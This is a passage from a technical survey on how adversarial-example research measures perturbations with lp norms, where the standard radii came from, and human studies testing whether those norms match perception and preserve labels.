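A later argument for l2 comes from certified robustness. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) cites several works that prove robustness to l2 attacks by adding random Gaussian noise to the input. These defenses classify many noisy copies of an image and return the most common answer.

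The proof compares the noisy copies of an image x with those of an altered image x + δ, which form two overlapping clouds. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the overlap depends only on the l2 norm of δ and the strength of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each pixel value and δ has an l2 norm of 0.5, the clouds overlap by about 62%. The share of copies that get any particular label can then differ by at most about 38 percentage points. If the network labels 95% of the noisy copies of x "cat", it must also label more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ "cat", so the system's answer stays the same.

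The weakness of l2 is that an attacker can concentrate the whole change in one place. A limit of 1.74 allows a faint change across a whole CIFAR-10 photograph, but it also allows a moderate change to a small patch or one pixel turned fully white. With a larger limit, the attacker can hide or redraw something important. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues tested their digit classifier against l2 perturbations of size 4.5 and remarked that the resulting images could confuse even a human.

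### Counting pixels or words

The l0 norm describes an attacker who can reach only part of an input but has full control over that part. Carlini and Wagner report that Papernot and colleagues argued for this norm and used it as the main measure of security for a defence called defensive distillation. An early l0 attack from Papernot's group estimates how much changing each pixel would push the network towards the wrong answer, changes the most useful pixel, and repeats. It stops when the network gives the wrong answer or when it has changed so many pixels that someone would notice.

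A sticker on an object fits this description fairly well, since it replaces some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. But l0 ignores where the changes are. A 10 × 10 pixel sticker and 100 scattered pixels have the same l0 norm, although a person with one sticker can't produce the scattered pixels. A study of stickers therefore needs a rule about shape and position as well as a limit on the number of changed pixels.

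Research on fooling spam filters goes back to at least 2004, according to the timeline in Goodfellow's lecture. Counting changes is more natural for spam because a simple filter records only whether each word in its vocabulary is present. Every entry is 0 or 1, so the changes can be measured only by how many words the spammer added or removed. The count doesn't show whether the message has kept its meaning, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence.

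The l0 norm is also the hardest of the three to search exhaustively. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, without counting the choice of colours, so the early attack selected pixels one at a time.

### Why researchers accept all three

Carlini and Wagner make only a modest case for these norms. They rely on earlier work suggesting that the norms are "reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance", but add that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". They decline to say which is best and leave designing a better metric to future work. They use all three because most existing papers had used one of them, and because supporters of defensive distillation had claimed security under two. That is a sound reason for attacking a defence under the norms its supporters used, but it isn't evidence that those norms match what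 people see.

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines an adversarial example as visually indistinguishable from a natural input. Because that is hard to define rigorously, it uses the l-infinity norm as "the most popular alternative". It acknowledges that such norms don't measure perceptual similarity adequately, and expresses hope that work on the simplified problem will eventually help with more realistic ones.

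The other reasons for using a norm are practical. Most strong attacks use projected gradient descent, which Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018) describe in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes. If a step takes the image outside the permitted set, the attack moves it to the nearest point inside, which is called projection. For l-infinity, the attack cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. For l2, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε, and for l0 it keeps the largest changes up to the permitted number and undoes the others. No comparable procedure finds the nearest natural-looking image.

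The lecture notes also say that the choice of permitted changes is "domain-specific" and needs careful thought about the problem. They then use an l-infinity ball for the rest of the lecture.

Norms also make proofs possible. Many networks are built from linear pieces, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network behaves like a linear classifier within each one. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, use the distance from an image x to the boundary between its correct class c and another class s within such a region:

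distance = (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖V_c − V_s‖_q.

The numerator is the gap between the network's scores for the two classes. The denominator is the size of the difference between their weights, measured in the lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the perturbation is measured in the lp norm. For an l2 perturbation, q is also 2. For an l-infinity perturbation, q is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights.

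Suppose the gap between two class scores is 2 and the classes' weights differ by 0.05 for each of 3,072 input values. The l-infinity distance to the decision boundary is 2/(0.05 × 3,072) ≈ 0.013, or just over 3/255. The l2 distance is 2/(0.05 × √3,072) ≈ 0.72. A program can compute these distances almost instantly, but they are guaranteed only within the linear region.

A shared norm and radius lets research groups compare defences without hiring the same human judges, but the comparison works only within one norm. For example, *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses l-infinity limits of 0.1 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10, with l2 limits of 2.8 and 0.87. These l2 limits equal the l-infinity limits multiplied by √d, a pairing that Fawzi and colleagues called unfair. Each l2 ball contains the corresponding l-infinity ball, so a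 perfect l2 attack would do at least as much damage to any model. A lower l2 score under these limits therefore doesn't mean that the model is especially weak against l2 changes.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of norm balls can admit that the balls leave out most realistic inputs and still argue that a good model must be robust within them. Fawzi and colleagues reason that if people would give the same label to every image within a distance η of x, a classifier that changes its answer within that distance must be wrong on at least one of those images. A model that is right on every acceptable image must therefore be right throughout this small ball, although being right there doesn't make it right elsewhere.

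They illustrate the value of such a test with a toy task, telling vertical from horizontal lines. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the pictures with vertical lines and slightly darker in the others, which gives a faint clue to the answer. In pictures of 2 × 2 pixels with a brightness shift of 0.05, a linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every picture right, but a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.1 can change its answer. Another classifier, which compares pairs of pixels, also gets every picture right, and changing its answer takes a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 0.71, which leaves the line halfway between vertical and horizontal. A small-ball test shows which classifier relies on the faint clue, which ordinary accuracy can't do.

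This defence works only if the ball is sound, and the estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues gives reason to doubt that for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The inputs in the ball must also be able to occur in practice, which many of the signals in the CERN study cannot.

The necessary-condition argument is also more useful for exposing failures than for ranking defences. As Fawzi and colleagues note, a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust at any radius, but such a model is useless. Even among accurate models, one that withstands more attacks in a small ball may be no better at handling rotated or partly covered objects.

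The argument is most convincing at very small radii. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Nobody can see such a change, so there is little reason to doubt that the original label still applies.

### Where the usual radii came from

The customary l-infinity limits are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The reasons behind them are thin.

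Goodfellow and colleagues used a limit of 0.25 for MNIST because they reasoned that each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink". They thought a classifier should therefore handle perturbations within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in each direction. Madry and colleagues trained their 2017 model with a limit of 0.3.

The ink argument gives no reason to choose one of these figures over another. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, rounding would undo any change smaller than 0.5, so 0.25, 0.3 and 0.49 would be equally safe. But real digits have grey edges, and readers respond to faint strokes that rounding would remove. When Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by at most 0.4 per pixel, people read many of them as different digits, so only tests with readers can show where the limit should be. Fawzi and colleagues also calculated a limit of about 0.3 from volumes, but they were comparing two norms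 and involved no readers.

For CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues trained with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Later papers disagree about what people can see at this level:

- Araujo and colleagues use 0.03, which is almost 8/255, and describe it as the largest value that avoids visible changes.
- *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) places the limit of visibility at 16/255. It considers the class severely altered only beyond 30/255, and illustrates both levels with example images.
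- *Tropical Decision Boundaries* treats 4/255 as a common value.

The two limits for visibility differ by a factor of two. The suggestion that classes are preserved up to 30/255 is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that some are already lost at 8/255.

The ImageNet limit of 4/255 seems to rest on convention as well. A smaller limit makes some sense for larger pictures, because the damage an attacker can do to a linear classifier grows with the number of values. But the ImageNet limit allows a larger change in l2 norm. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives an l2 norm of about 6.1, compared with 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255.

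Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, still call 8/255 the well-established standard for imperceptible attacks on CIFAR-10, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses the same limit. Whatever its original basis, keeping this limit lets researchers compare new results with years of earlier ones.

### Six experts and a ballot paper

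Kamal and colleagues had no such convention to follow, so they asked people. They studied machine-learning models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The imagined attacker controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to blank bubbles, so that the model counts them as votes for the attacker's candidate. Voters mustn't suspect that someone has already marked or tampered with the ballot.

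The images were greyscale and had 40 × 50 = 2,000 pixels. The researchers ran six kinds of attack at six strengths each and showed printed examples to six US election security experts. The experts chose the imperceptible level for each attack by majority vote. The table gives their choices for five of the attacks, including one that uses the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

| What the attack limits | Levels tested | Level chosen |
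|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 255, each divided by 255 | 16/255 |
| l2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 15, 45 | 2 |
| l1 | 2, 4, 8, 20, 200, 2,000 | 20 |
| l0 | 1, 10, 20, 200, 500 and 2,000 pixels | 1 pixel |
| At most 20 pixels, with a limit on the change to each | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 255, each divided by 255 | 64/255 |

The experts' l-infinity limit is twice the CIFAR-10 standard, so a radius chosen for one kind of image should not be reused for another. Their other choices suggest that both the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes mattered. They chose a limit of one pixel over a limit of ten when pixels could change completely, but accepted a limit of 20 when each change was at most a quarter of the range.

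This procedure is better than borrowing a number because the judges looked at printed ballots like those a voter would hold, but it is still rough. With six judges, a majority vote can pass noise that two of them noticed. The tested levels were also far apart, so the true l-infinity threshold could be anywhere from 16/255 to just under 32/255. Experts who know about the attack may also notice more than a voter would, so their limits may exclude some noise that would work in a real election.

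The experiment also showed that testing only digital images can mislead researchers about which norm's attacks do the most damage in print. On digital images, the l-infinity and l2 attacks at the chosen levels reduced the robust accuracy of two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, to 0%, while the one-pixel attack left them at 88.9% and 99.8%. The researchers then printed and scanned the images and cleaned up the scans with a denoising network. After this, both networks classified every image from the l-infinity attack correctly. The l1 attack did the most damage to three of the four models tested, and reduced VGG-16 to 70.8%.

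### Equal volume, almost no overlap

The choice of norm matters more in high dimensions than in two. Araujo and colleagues prove that if an l-infinity ball and an l2 ball have the same centre and equal volume, the fraction of their volume that they share shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, where the balls are a square and a circle, they share about 91% of their area.

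At a random point in the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 changes is equally likely to be anywhere between −8/255 and 8/255, so the average squared change is a third of (8/255)². With so many values, the l2 norm of the whole change is almost always close to 8/255 × √(3,072/3) ≈ 1.00. The l2 ball of equal volume has a radius of only about 0.84, and by the formula in the proof, it contains less than one part in 10¹³ of the l-infinity ball.

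A random point in the l2 ball usually lies outside the l-infinity ball. About 120 of its 3,072 changes exceed 8/255, and a single change that large puts the point outside.

Attackers don't pick points at random, so we can't infer from these volumes how well a defence against attacks bounded in one norm works against attacks bounded in another. Araujo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with limits of about 0.03 for l-infinity and 0.8 for l2, which give balls of roughly equal volume. The table shows how many images each model classified correctly.

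| Attacked images used in training | Unmodified images | l-infinity attack | l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| l-infinity | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| l2 | 85% | 37% | 52% |
| Both, mixed at random | 80% | 40% | 55% |

Training on one norm gave considerable protection against the other. In Araujo and colleagues' table, l-infinity training raised accuracy under l2 attack from 0% to 37%, although they describe its l2 robustness as "almost null". Training on l2 examples raised it to 52%, so the choice of norm still matters. Mixed training came within three points of the best single-norm result against l-infinity attacks and slightly exceeded it against l2 attacks, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by five points.

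The l2 attacks adapted to the defence by concentrating their changes on fewer values, which training on l-infinity examples had not covered. The largest change to any value averaged 0.075 against an undefended model and 0.2 against the model trained on l-infinity examples, while the l2 norm was 0.83 in both cases.

Other studies disagree on whether training against attacks in one norm protects a model against attacks in another. Madry and colleagues reported that their digit model, trained only on l-infinity adversarial examples, kept quite good accuracy under l2 attacks of size up to 4.5. Croce and Hein cite several later studies in which models trained this way were no more robust than ordinary ones to small perturbations in other norms. The more favourable results may partly reflect weaker attacks, since measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack.

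Robustness proofs carry over from one norm to another even less well than training does. A proof for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031) automatically covers l2 changes only up to the same size, because an attacker could concentrate the whole l2 change in one input value. This radius is less than a twenty-fifth of that of the l2 ball with the same volume as the l-infinity ball.

Croce and Hein show that if a CIFAR-10 model is proven robust to l-infinity changes up to 8/255 and to l1 changes up to 1, it is also robust to l2 changes up to about 0.036. If the model is linear throughout both balls, that limit rises to about 0.18. Croce and Hein therefore trained networks to have larger linear regions around the training images, and produced the first models with useful proofs for l1, l2 and l-infinity at once.

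## Testing whether norms match what people see

Carlini and Wagner defended the three common norms as reasonable approximations of what people perceive. Researchers can test that view by making images at known distances from an original and asking people about them. Two studies from 2018 and 2019 did this with designs that others can reuse. In the first, participants named what a picture showed, and in the second, they strengthened a change until they noticed it.

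### Two ways for a norm to fail

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) splits the claim that images close to each other look alike into two conditions. Let x be the original image, x′ an altered one, and D a distance such as the l2 norm of their difference.

- Nearness is *necessary* for similarity if every x′ that looks similar to x has D(x, x′) ≤ ε.
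- Nearness is *sufficient* for similarity if every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε looks similar to x.

If nearness is necessary for perceptual similarity, the norm ball is complete, and if it is sufficient, the ball is sound. A single counterexample refutes either condition, so a test can search for counterexamples and doesn't need a representative sample.

### Small rotations, large distances

Sharif and colleagues use two CIFAR-10 photographs from earlier work, slightly rotated and shifted, to show that an image can look similar to the original without being close to it in norm. A network labels the altered dog image "cat" and the altered horse image "truck", though both animals are as recognisable as before. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ from the original. The l2 distance is at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, and the l-infinity distance is at least 0.87, out of a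 possible 1.

A larger radius can't solve this. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around any photograph contains a blank grey picture. A ball of radius 0.87 contains the rotated dog, but also the grey picture and many others that show no dog.

Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, measured how far a photograph has to be rotated or shifted before people notice, whereas Sharif and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the moved pictures looked like the originals. Observers saw an original and a transformed copy and had to pick the copy. Guessing is right half the time, so the researchers set the threshold where people were right 75% of the time. The threshold was 3.6° for rotation and 0.23° of visual angle for a sideways shift. That shift is about 15 pixels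 in a picture 454 pixels wide on the display used for a related experiment in *RAID-Database* (Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues, 2024).

They compared these thresholds with the root-mean-square pixel difference, which is the l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. To set a visibility threshold for this distance, they used a public collection of distorted images with human ratings to work out how the distance relates to the ratings. They then had five observers make 1,500 choices to find the rating at which a distortion becomes noticeable. By that standard, an ImageNet photograph has visibly changed after a rotation of 0.19° or a shift of 0.036°. People needed about 19 times as much rotation and six times as much shift to notice a change. The human rotation threshold is uncertain by about 1.5° either way, which is far too little to explain the difference.

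Changes of colour and texture give similar evidence. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often viewers preferred the attacked image, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Relaxing the limit on an ordinary pixel attack until its l-infinity norm averaged 0.347 cut the score from 0.497 to 0.332. For two attacks that alter texture or colour, larger changes lowered the score only from 0.433 to 0.406 and from 0.476 to 0.437, and neither drop was significant.

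### Three groups name the pictures

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues needed images that lie close to an original but look different. They asked separate groups to name what each image showed, rather than asking people how similar two images were, because images can be alike in many ways. If the groups disagree, the images clearly differ to people, but agreement only makes similarity likely, since two very different pictures can both show a cat.

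The 399 participants were divided among three studies, one for each norm, with 201 in the l0 study and 99 each in the l2 and l-infinity studies. In each study, one group saw only the original images, another saw only attacked images that fooled a network but were not meant to mislead people, and the third saw only images that the researchers had built to mislead both. Each person labelled 25 images, using ten possible labels, and rated their confidence from one to five.

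| Norm and images | Originals | Attacked, not meant to mislead people | Built to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0, handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages give the average share of correct labels. In the l0 study, a standard attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. A team member then edited the same 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784. By majority vote, participants got none of the edited digits right.

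For the other two norms, a program made two groups of altered images from 100 photographs. It used structural similarity, a score that compares brightness, contrast and local structure in two images, and raised the score for one group and lowered it for the other. In the l2 study, every altered image was at a distance of exactly 6 from its original. Accuracy still differed by 32 percentage points between the two groups, so the direction of a change matters as well as its length.

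Confidence ratings suggest that the digits and the photographs failed in different ways. People who saw the edited digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals (4.19 against 4.47), so they were reading a different digit. Confidence fell to about 3 for the misleading photographs, which suggests that many had become hard to recognise without looking like anything else. Participants had no "cannot tell" option, and if everyone who failed to recognise a photograph guessed at random among the ten labels, the 36% in the l-infinity study would correspond to real recognition of about 29%.

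The misleading images show what a norm ball can contain, but not how common such images are or how often ordinary attacks produce them. Sharif and colleagues warn against concluding that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were visible.

The radii were also large. The l-infinity limit of 0.1, which Sharif and colleagues took from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, is 25.5/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. At this radius, even the images not meant to mislead people lowered people's accuracy from 91% to 79%. The l2 distance of 6 is more than three times the 1.74 that results from changing every value by 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that a smaller radius might be enough to keep images similar, but point out that attacks might then also fail to fool the network.

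Borji's pilot with five people gives a rough comparison at a similar distance. Participants correctly named 63% of CIFAR-10 images altered by an l2 distance of at least 5 when the perturbation came from an attack designed to preserve the network's answer, and 50% when it was random noise of the same size. With so few judgements, the difference could be due to chance. Both figures are well below the 89% that Sharif and colleagues found at an l2 distance of 6 with images chosen for their structural similarity, though Borji's participants could also answer "cannot tell".

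### Finding the just noticeable difference

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, objected that people notice changes to a normal-sized picture that are far too small to make them misname it. They therefore measured the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change to an image that an observer detects.

They tested a whole family of norms. For a perturbation δ and any p above zero, the p-norm is

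‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting p to 2 gives the l2 norm, and the l-infinity norm is the limit as p grows. The hypothesis was that, for some value of p, each photograph has a radius at which a typical person starts to notice changes, whatever form they take. The radius could differ between photographs, so the hypothesis is less restrictive than a benchmark that uses a single ε for every image.

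The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. The researchers prepared ten patterns of change for each photograph, two from standard attacks and eight artificial. Participants started with the original and pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the pattern one step at a time, or the left arrow key to weaken it, as far back as the original. They submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different. They could give up if they still saw no difference when an artificial pattern reached its maximum strength of 128.

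Four extra trials checked whether participants were paying attention. In each, a very noisy picture suddenly appeared at step 20, and participants had to stop between steps 18 and 22 to pass. The analysis uses only the answers of the 42 participants, out of 68, who passed all four checks.

### One test for every p

The eight artificial patterns allow a test that requires neither p nor the radius. Each changes a chosen set of s values by the same amount a, on the 0–255 scale, and leaves the others alone. Its p-norm is therefore

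(s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p).

Two patterns that change the same number of values at the same strength have equal norms for every p. If norms match what people see, people should notice both patterns at the same strength.

One pattern changed the red values of 288 scattered pixels in the cat photograph, and another changed those of 288 pixels around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 and the change around the eyes at 37. If there were no real difference, a gap like this would arise about once in 100,000 experiments. No p-norm can account for the gap, because p-norms don't depend on where the changes are. The l0 count also can't explain why people noticed the patterns only above a certain strength, because it is 288 for both patterns at every strength.

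Two further comparisons on the panda photograph suggest that p-norms do not match what people see. Changing the red value of 288 scattered pixels became noticeable at a median strength of 57.5, while changing all three colours in 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values, became noticeable at 31. People noticed a change to the central 101 × 101 square at a strength of 6 but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. The whole-picture change includes the change to the square, so at equal strength it is at least as large under every p-norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the edges of the square.

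The study used only three photographs, and every participant saw the trials in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected some patterns more than others. Still, the hypothesis was supposed to hold for every image and pattern, and a gap between 62 and 37 is hard to attribute to trial order alone.

### Which norm comes closest

A norm that doesn't describe perception exactly may still be a useful approximation. A perfect measure would put every just noticeably altered version of a photograph at the same distance from the original. Sen and colleagues therefore looked for the measure whose distances varied least, and the 3-norm did best. It cubes each change before adding, so it gives large changes more weight than l2 does, but it still counts the smaller changes that l-infinity ignores. The alternatives they tried, including structural similarity and distances between a network's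 internal features, fitted worse, although *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that another learned distance tracked people's judgements better than l2.

*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, uses a simpler score. It takes the typical just-noticeable distance for each pattern and divides the largest by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1.

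| Photograph | l2 | 3-norm | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Macaw | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14.0 |

By this score, the 3-norm is best for the macaw and the cat, but l-infinity is best for the panda. A score of 14 means that a radius large enough to include every change people missed is 14 times the radius needed to exclude every change they noticed. The true ratios are probably higher, because the table leaves out trials in which people gave up. Participants gave up on about half of their trials with a single changed value, even at a strength of 128.

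The score is fair for comparing p-norms, since doubling a perturbation doubles all of them, but it is less fair to other measures. Taking the square root of the structural similarity distance would reduce its score on the cat from 11,786 to about 109, even though exactly the same images would be allowed if the limit were square-rooted too. The very large scores for some alternatives therefore partly reflect their units.

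The l1 norm also didn't match people's judgments in a smaller experiment. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants saw an original with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to it. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from the l1 ranking.

Sen and colleagues found that the common l-infinity limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale excludes some attacks that people don't notice and allows some changes that they do. When the researchers changed a small rectangle in the middle of a photograph of a cat, the classifier Inception v3 began to label the image "lynx" at a strength of 20, but people noticed nothing until the strength reached 35. In a photograph of a panda, people noticed the pattern from a standard attack at a strength of 4.

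### Noticing a change and misnaming an object

People still call the panda a panda when the image has a visible pattern on it. The study by Sen and colleagues can therefore show that a ball contains visibly altered images, but not that any of them has lost its label. The naming study by Sharif and colleagues can detect a changed label, but would miss a blatant alteration that leaves the object recognisable. The naming test suits research on pirated broadcasts, where viewers only need to follow the fight. The just noticeable difference suits an attack that must go unnoticed when viewers compare the image with the original.

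Many real viewers never see the original, which makes a change harder to spot. Sen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, since their participants started from the original and could return to it. To test viewers who haven't seen the original, researchers can mix altered and unaltered images, show them one at a time and ask whether each looks altered. They need to report the answers for unaltered images too, because a participant who calls every image altered would label all the altered ones correctly.

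The just noticeable difference procedure also depends on how cautious people are, since each participant decides when a difference is worth submitting. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) describes a stricter method. Participants saw the original and the distorted picture for one second each, in random order, and said which looked more distorted. A standard procedure varied the strength of the distortion over 120 trials, and the threshold was the strength at which a person was right 75% of the time. This method removes most of the effect of caution but takes far longer. The 30 combinations of photograph and pattern in the study by Sen and colleagues would need 3,600 trials per person instead of 30.

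### Newer experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated either study directly. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover related questions, mostly as checks on a new attack or defence, and their results differ on how visible perturbations at the usual limits are.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* surveyed 330 people, who identified more than 80% of bird photographs altered at 8/255 and a majority of those altered at 4/255, but almost always missed the weakest changes. The paper concludes that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice. However, most of the images were altered, and participants knew to look for tampering.

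*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection rates for an attack on models that process both images and text. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered images in random order. They identified 27.4% of the altered ones at a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and 42% at a limit of 16. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared photographs of faces side by side with altered copies, and did no better than chance at 4 on the same scale.

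These studies used different pictures, attacks and questions, so we can't attribute their disagreement to the norm alone. A second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier* avoids most of this problem by comparing four attacks at the same limit of 16. Ten participants each saw ten images from each attack and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. This is evidence against using the limit to measure visibility, but it doesn't test every p, because the attacks may have differed in other norms.

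The most careful recent measurements come from vision science and don't involve attacks. Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues began collecting data in 2024 and published the final version, *RAID-Dataset*, in *Scientific Data* in 2026. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons by 210 observers under controlled laboratory conditions. In each trial, observers saw two pairs of images and chose the pair with the larger difference. From these choices, the researchers calculated how quickly the perceived difference grows as a picture is rotated, shifted, enlarged or made noisier.

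Unlike a just noticeable difference, this method can measure differences well above the point where people first notice them. Daudén-Oliver and colleagues also used it to show that the same amount of noise is more visible in a picture with large flat areas than in one full of detail. This makes it a problem to use one radius for a whole dataset, since a radius that hides noise in a photograph of a forest may leave it obvious against a clear sky.

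### How papers justify their choice

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used p-norms. About 20% of these 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. Another 50% used them because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

Two recent papers are more careful, and describe the limit only as a bound on the attack. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, notes that an l-infinity limit doesn't show how much an image has been distorted, and doesn't call its perturbations imperceptible even at 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also uses 8/255 and makes "no claim of invisibility", because close inspection reveals the change in a minority of its images.

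## Checking that labels survive inside the ball

If a benchmark only tests whether a model recognizes what a picture shows, a perturbation can be visible without causing a problem. But if the perturbation changes what the picture shows, the model is scored against the wrong label, because the benchmark keeps the original one. Whether the norm ball around an image x contains such perturbations depends on ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that makes people give x a different label.

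### Over-sensitive and over-invariant models

Take a handwritten 3. Suppose that the nearest image people read as a 5 is at an l-infinity distance of 0.35, so ε*(x) = 0.35, and that a copy of the 3 with thicker strokes is at a distance of 0.9. With a radius of 0.3, a model can get everything in the ball right and still misread the thick 3. Such a model is too sensitive, since its answer changes when people's answer doesn't. With a radius of 0.4, the ball contains the 5, and the benchmark demands the answer "3" for it. A model that complies is too invariant. Tramèr and colleagues call x′ an *invariance adversarial example* if it lies in the ball and

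f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥.

No radius avoids both mistakes here. A better norm would reduce them but not eliminate them, since a norm that matched human rankings of every image would amount to a perfect classifier.

Adversarial training can make a model too invariant. Suppose the ball around an image of a 3 contains an image that people would read as a 5. At each training step, the attack searches the ball for an image that the model doesn't classify as a 3. The more closely the model's response to the strokes matches a person's, the more likely the search is to return the 5. The training procedure then penalises the model for correctly classifying that image as a 5.

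Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, divide the ball into images that keep their label and images that lose it. They argue that a model should ideally keep its answer on the first group and follow people's new answer on the second, but can give any answer where people can't assign a label. Ordinary adversarial training treats every image in the ball as if it kept its label. In their example, a CIFAR-10 frog looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255, but the training procedure still labels it "frog".

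Addepalli and colleagues also measured the effect of doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255. With one common method, accuracy on unmodified images fell from 81.12% to 64.93%. With TRADES, it fell from 80.53% to 75.30%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 49.42% to 35.12%. They attribute the drops to the conflicting labels. That probably explains some of the loss, but training against stronger attacks is also harder, and these figures don't show how much each contributes.

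### Digits that became other digits

Tramèr and colleagues experimented on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the only image dataset for which researchers had trained models to withstand large perturbations. They needed altered digits that stayed close to the originals but that people would read as different digits.

For each test digit, a program made copies of training digits from other classes, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted or resized. It picked the copy closest to the test digit, then moved each pixel of the test digit towards that copy by at most ε. For the l-infinity attack, it chose target classes that gave convincing results, so a 1 always became a 7 or a 4. A separate l0 attack changed only the patches of pixels that seemed to matter, and a typical success changed about 25 pixels. The program didn't use the models under test, so the researchers could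 use the same images on all of them. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. The table shows how many of the altered digits met the 70% agreement rule for a new label.

| Limit on the change | Changed by the program | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
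| l-infinity, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| l0 attack | 55% | – |

Ambiguous originals can't explain these results, because everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

The relative darkness of the old and new strokes could explain the jump from 26% to 88%. If ink is 1 and paper is 0, an attacker with a limit of 0.3 can fade an old stroke to 0.7 and draw a new one at 0.3, so the old stroke still stands out. With a limit of 0.4, the strokes are at 0.6 and 0.4, close enough that a viewer might see the new shape instead of the old one.

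At a radius of 0.4, the program changed 37% of its digits and the researcher changed 88%. A program's low rate may therefore mean only that it searched badly. All the figures in the table are lower bounds on the share of digits for which ε*(x) is within the radius.

The next table compares each model's usual robust accuracy with how often it agreed with people on the digits the program had changed. Binary-ABS is a classifier designed to resist attacks under several norms at once, and the last model was adversarially trained at ε = 0.3.

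| Model | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

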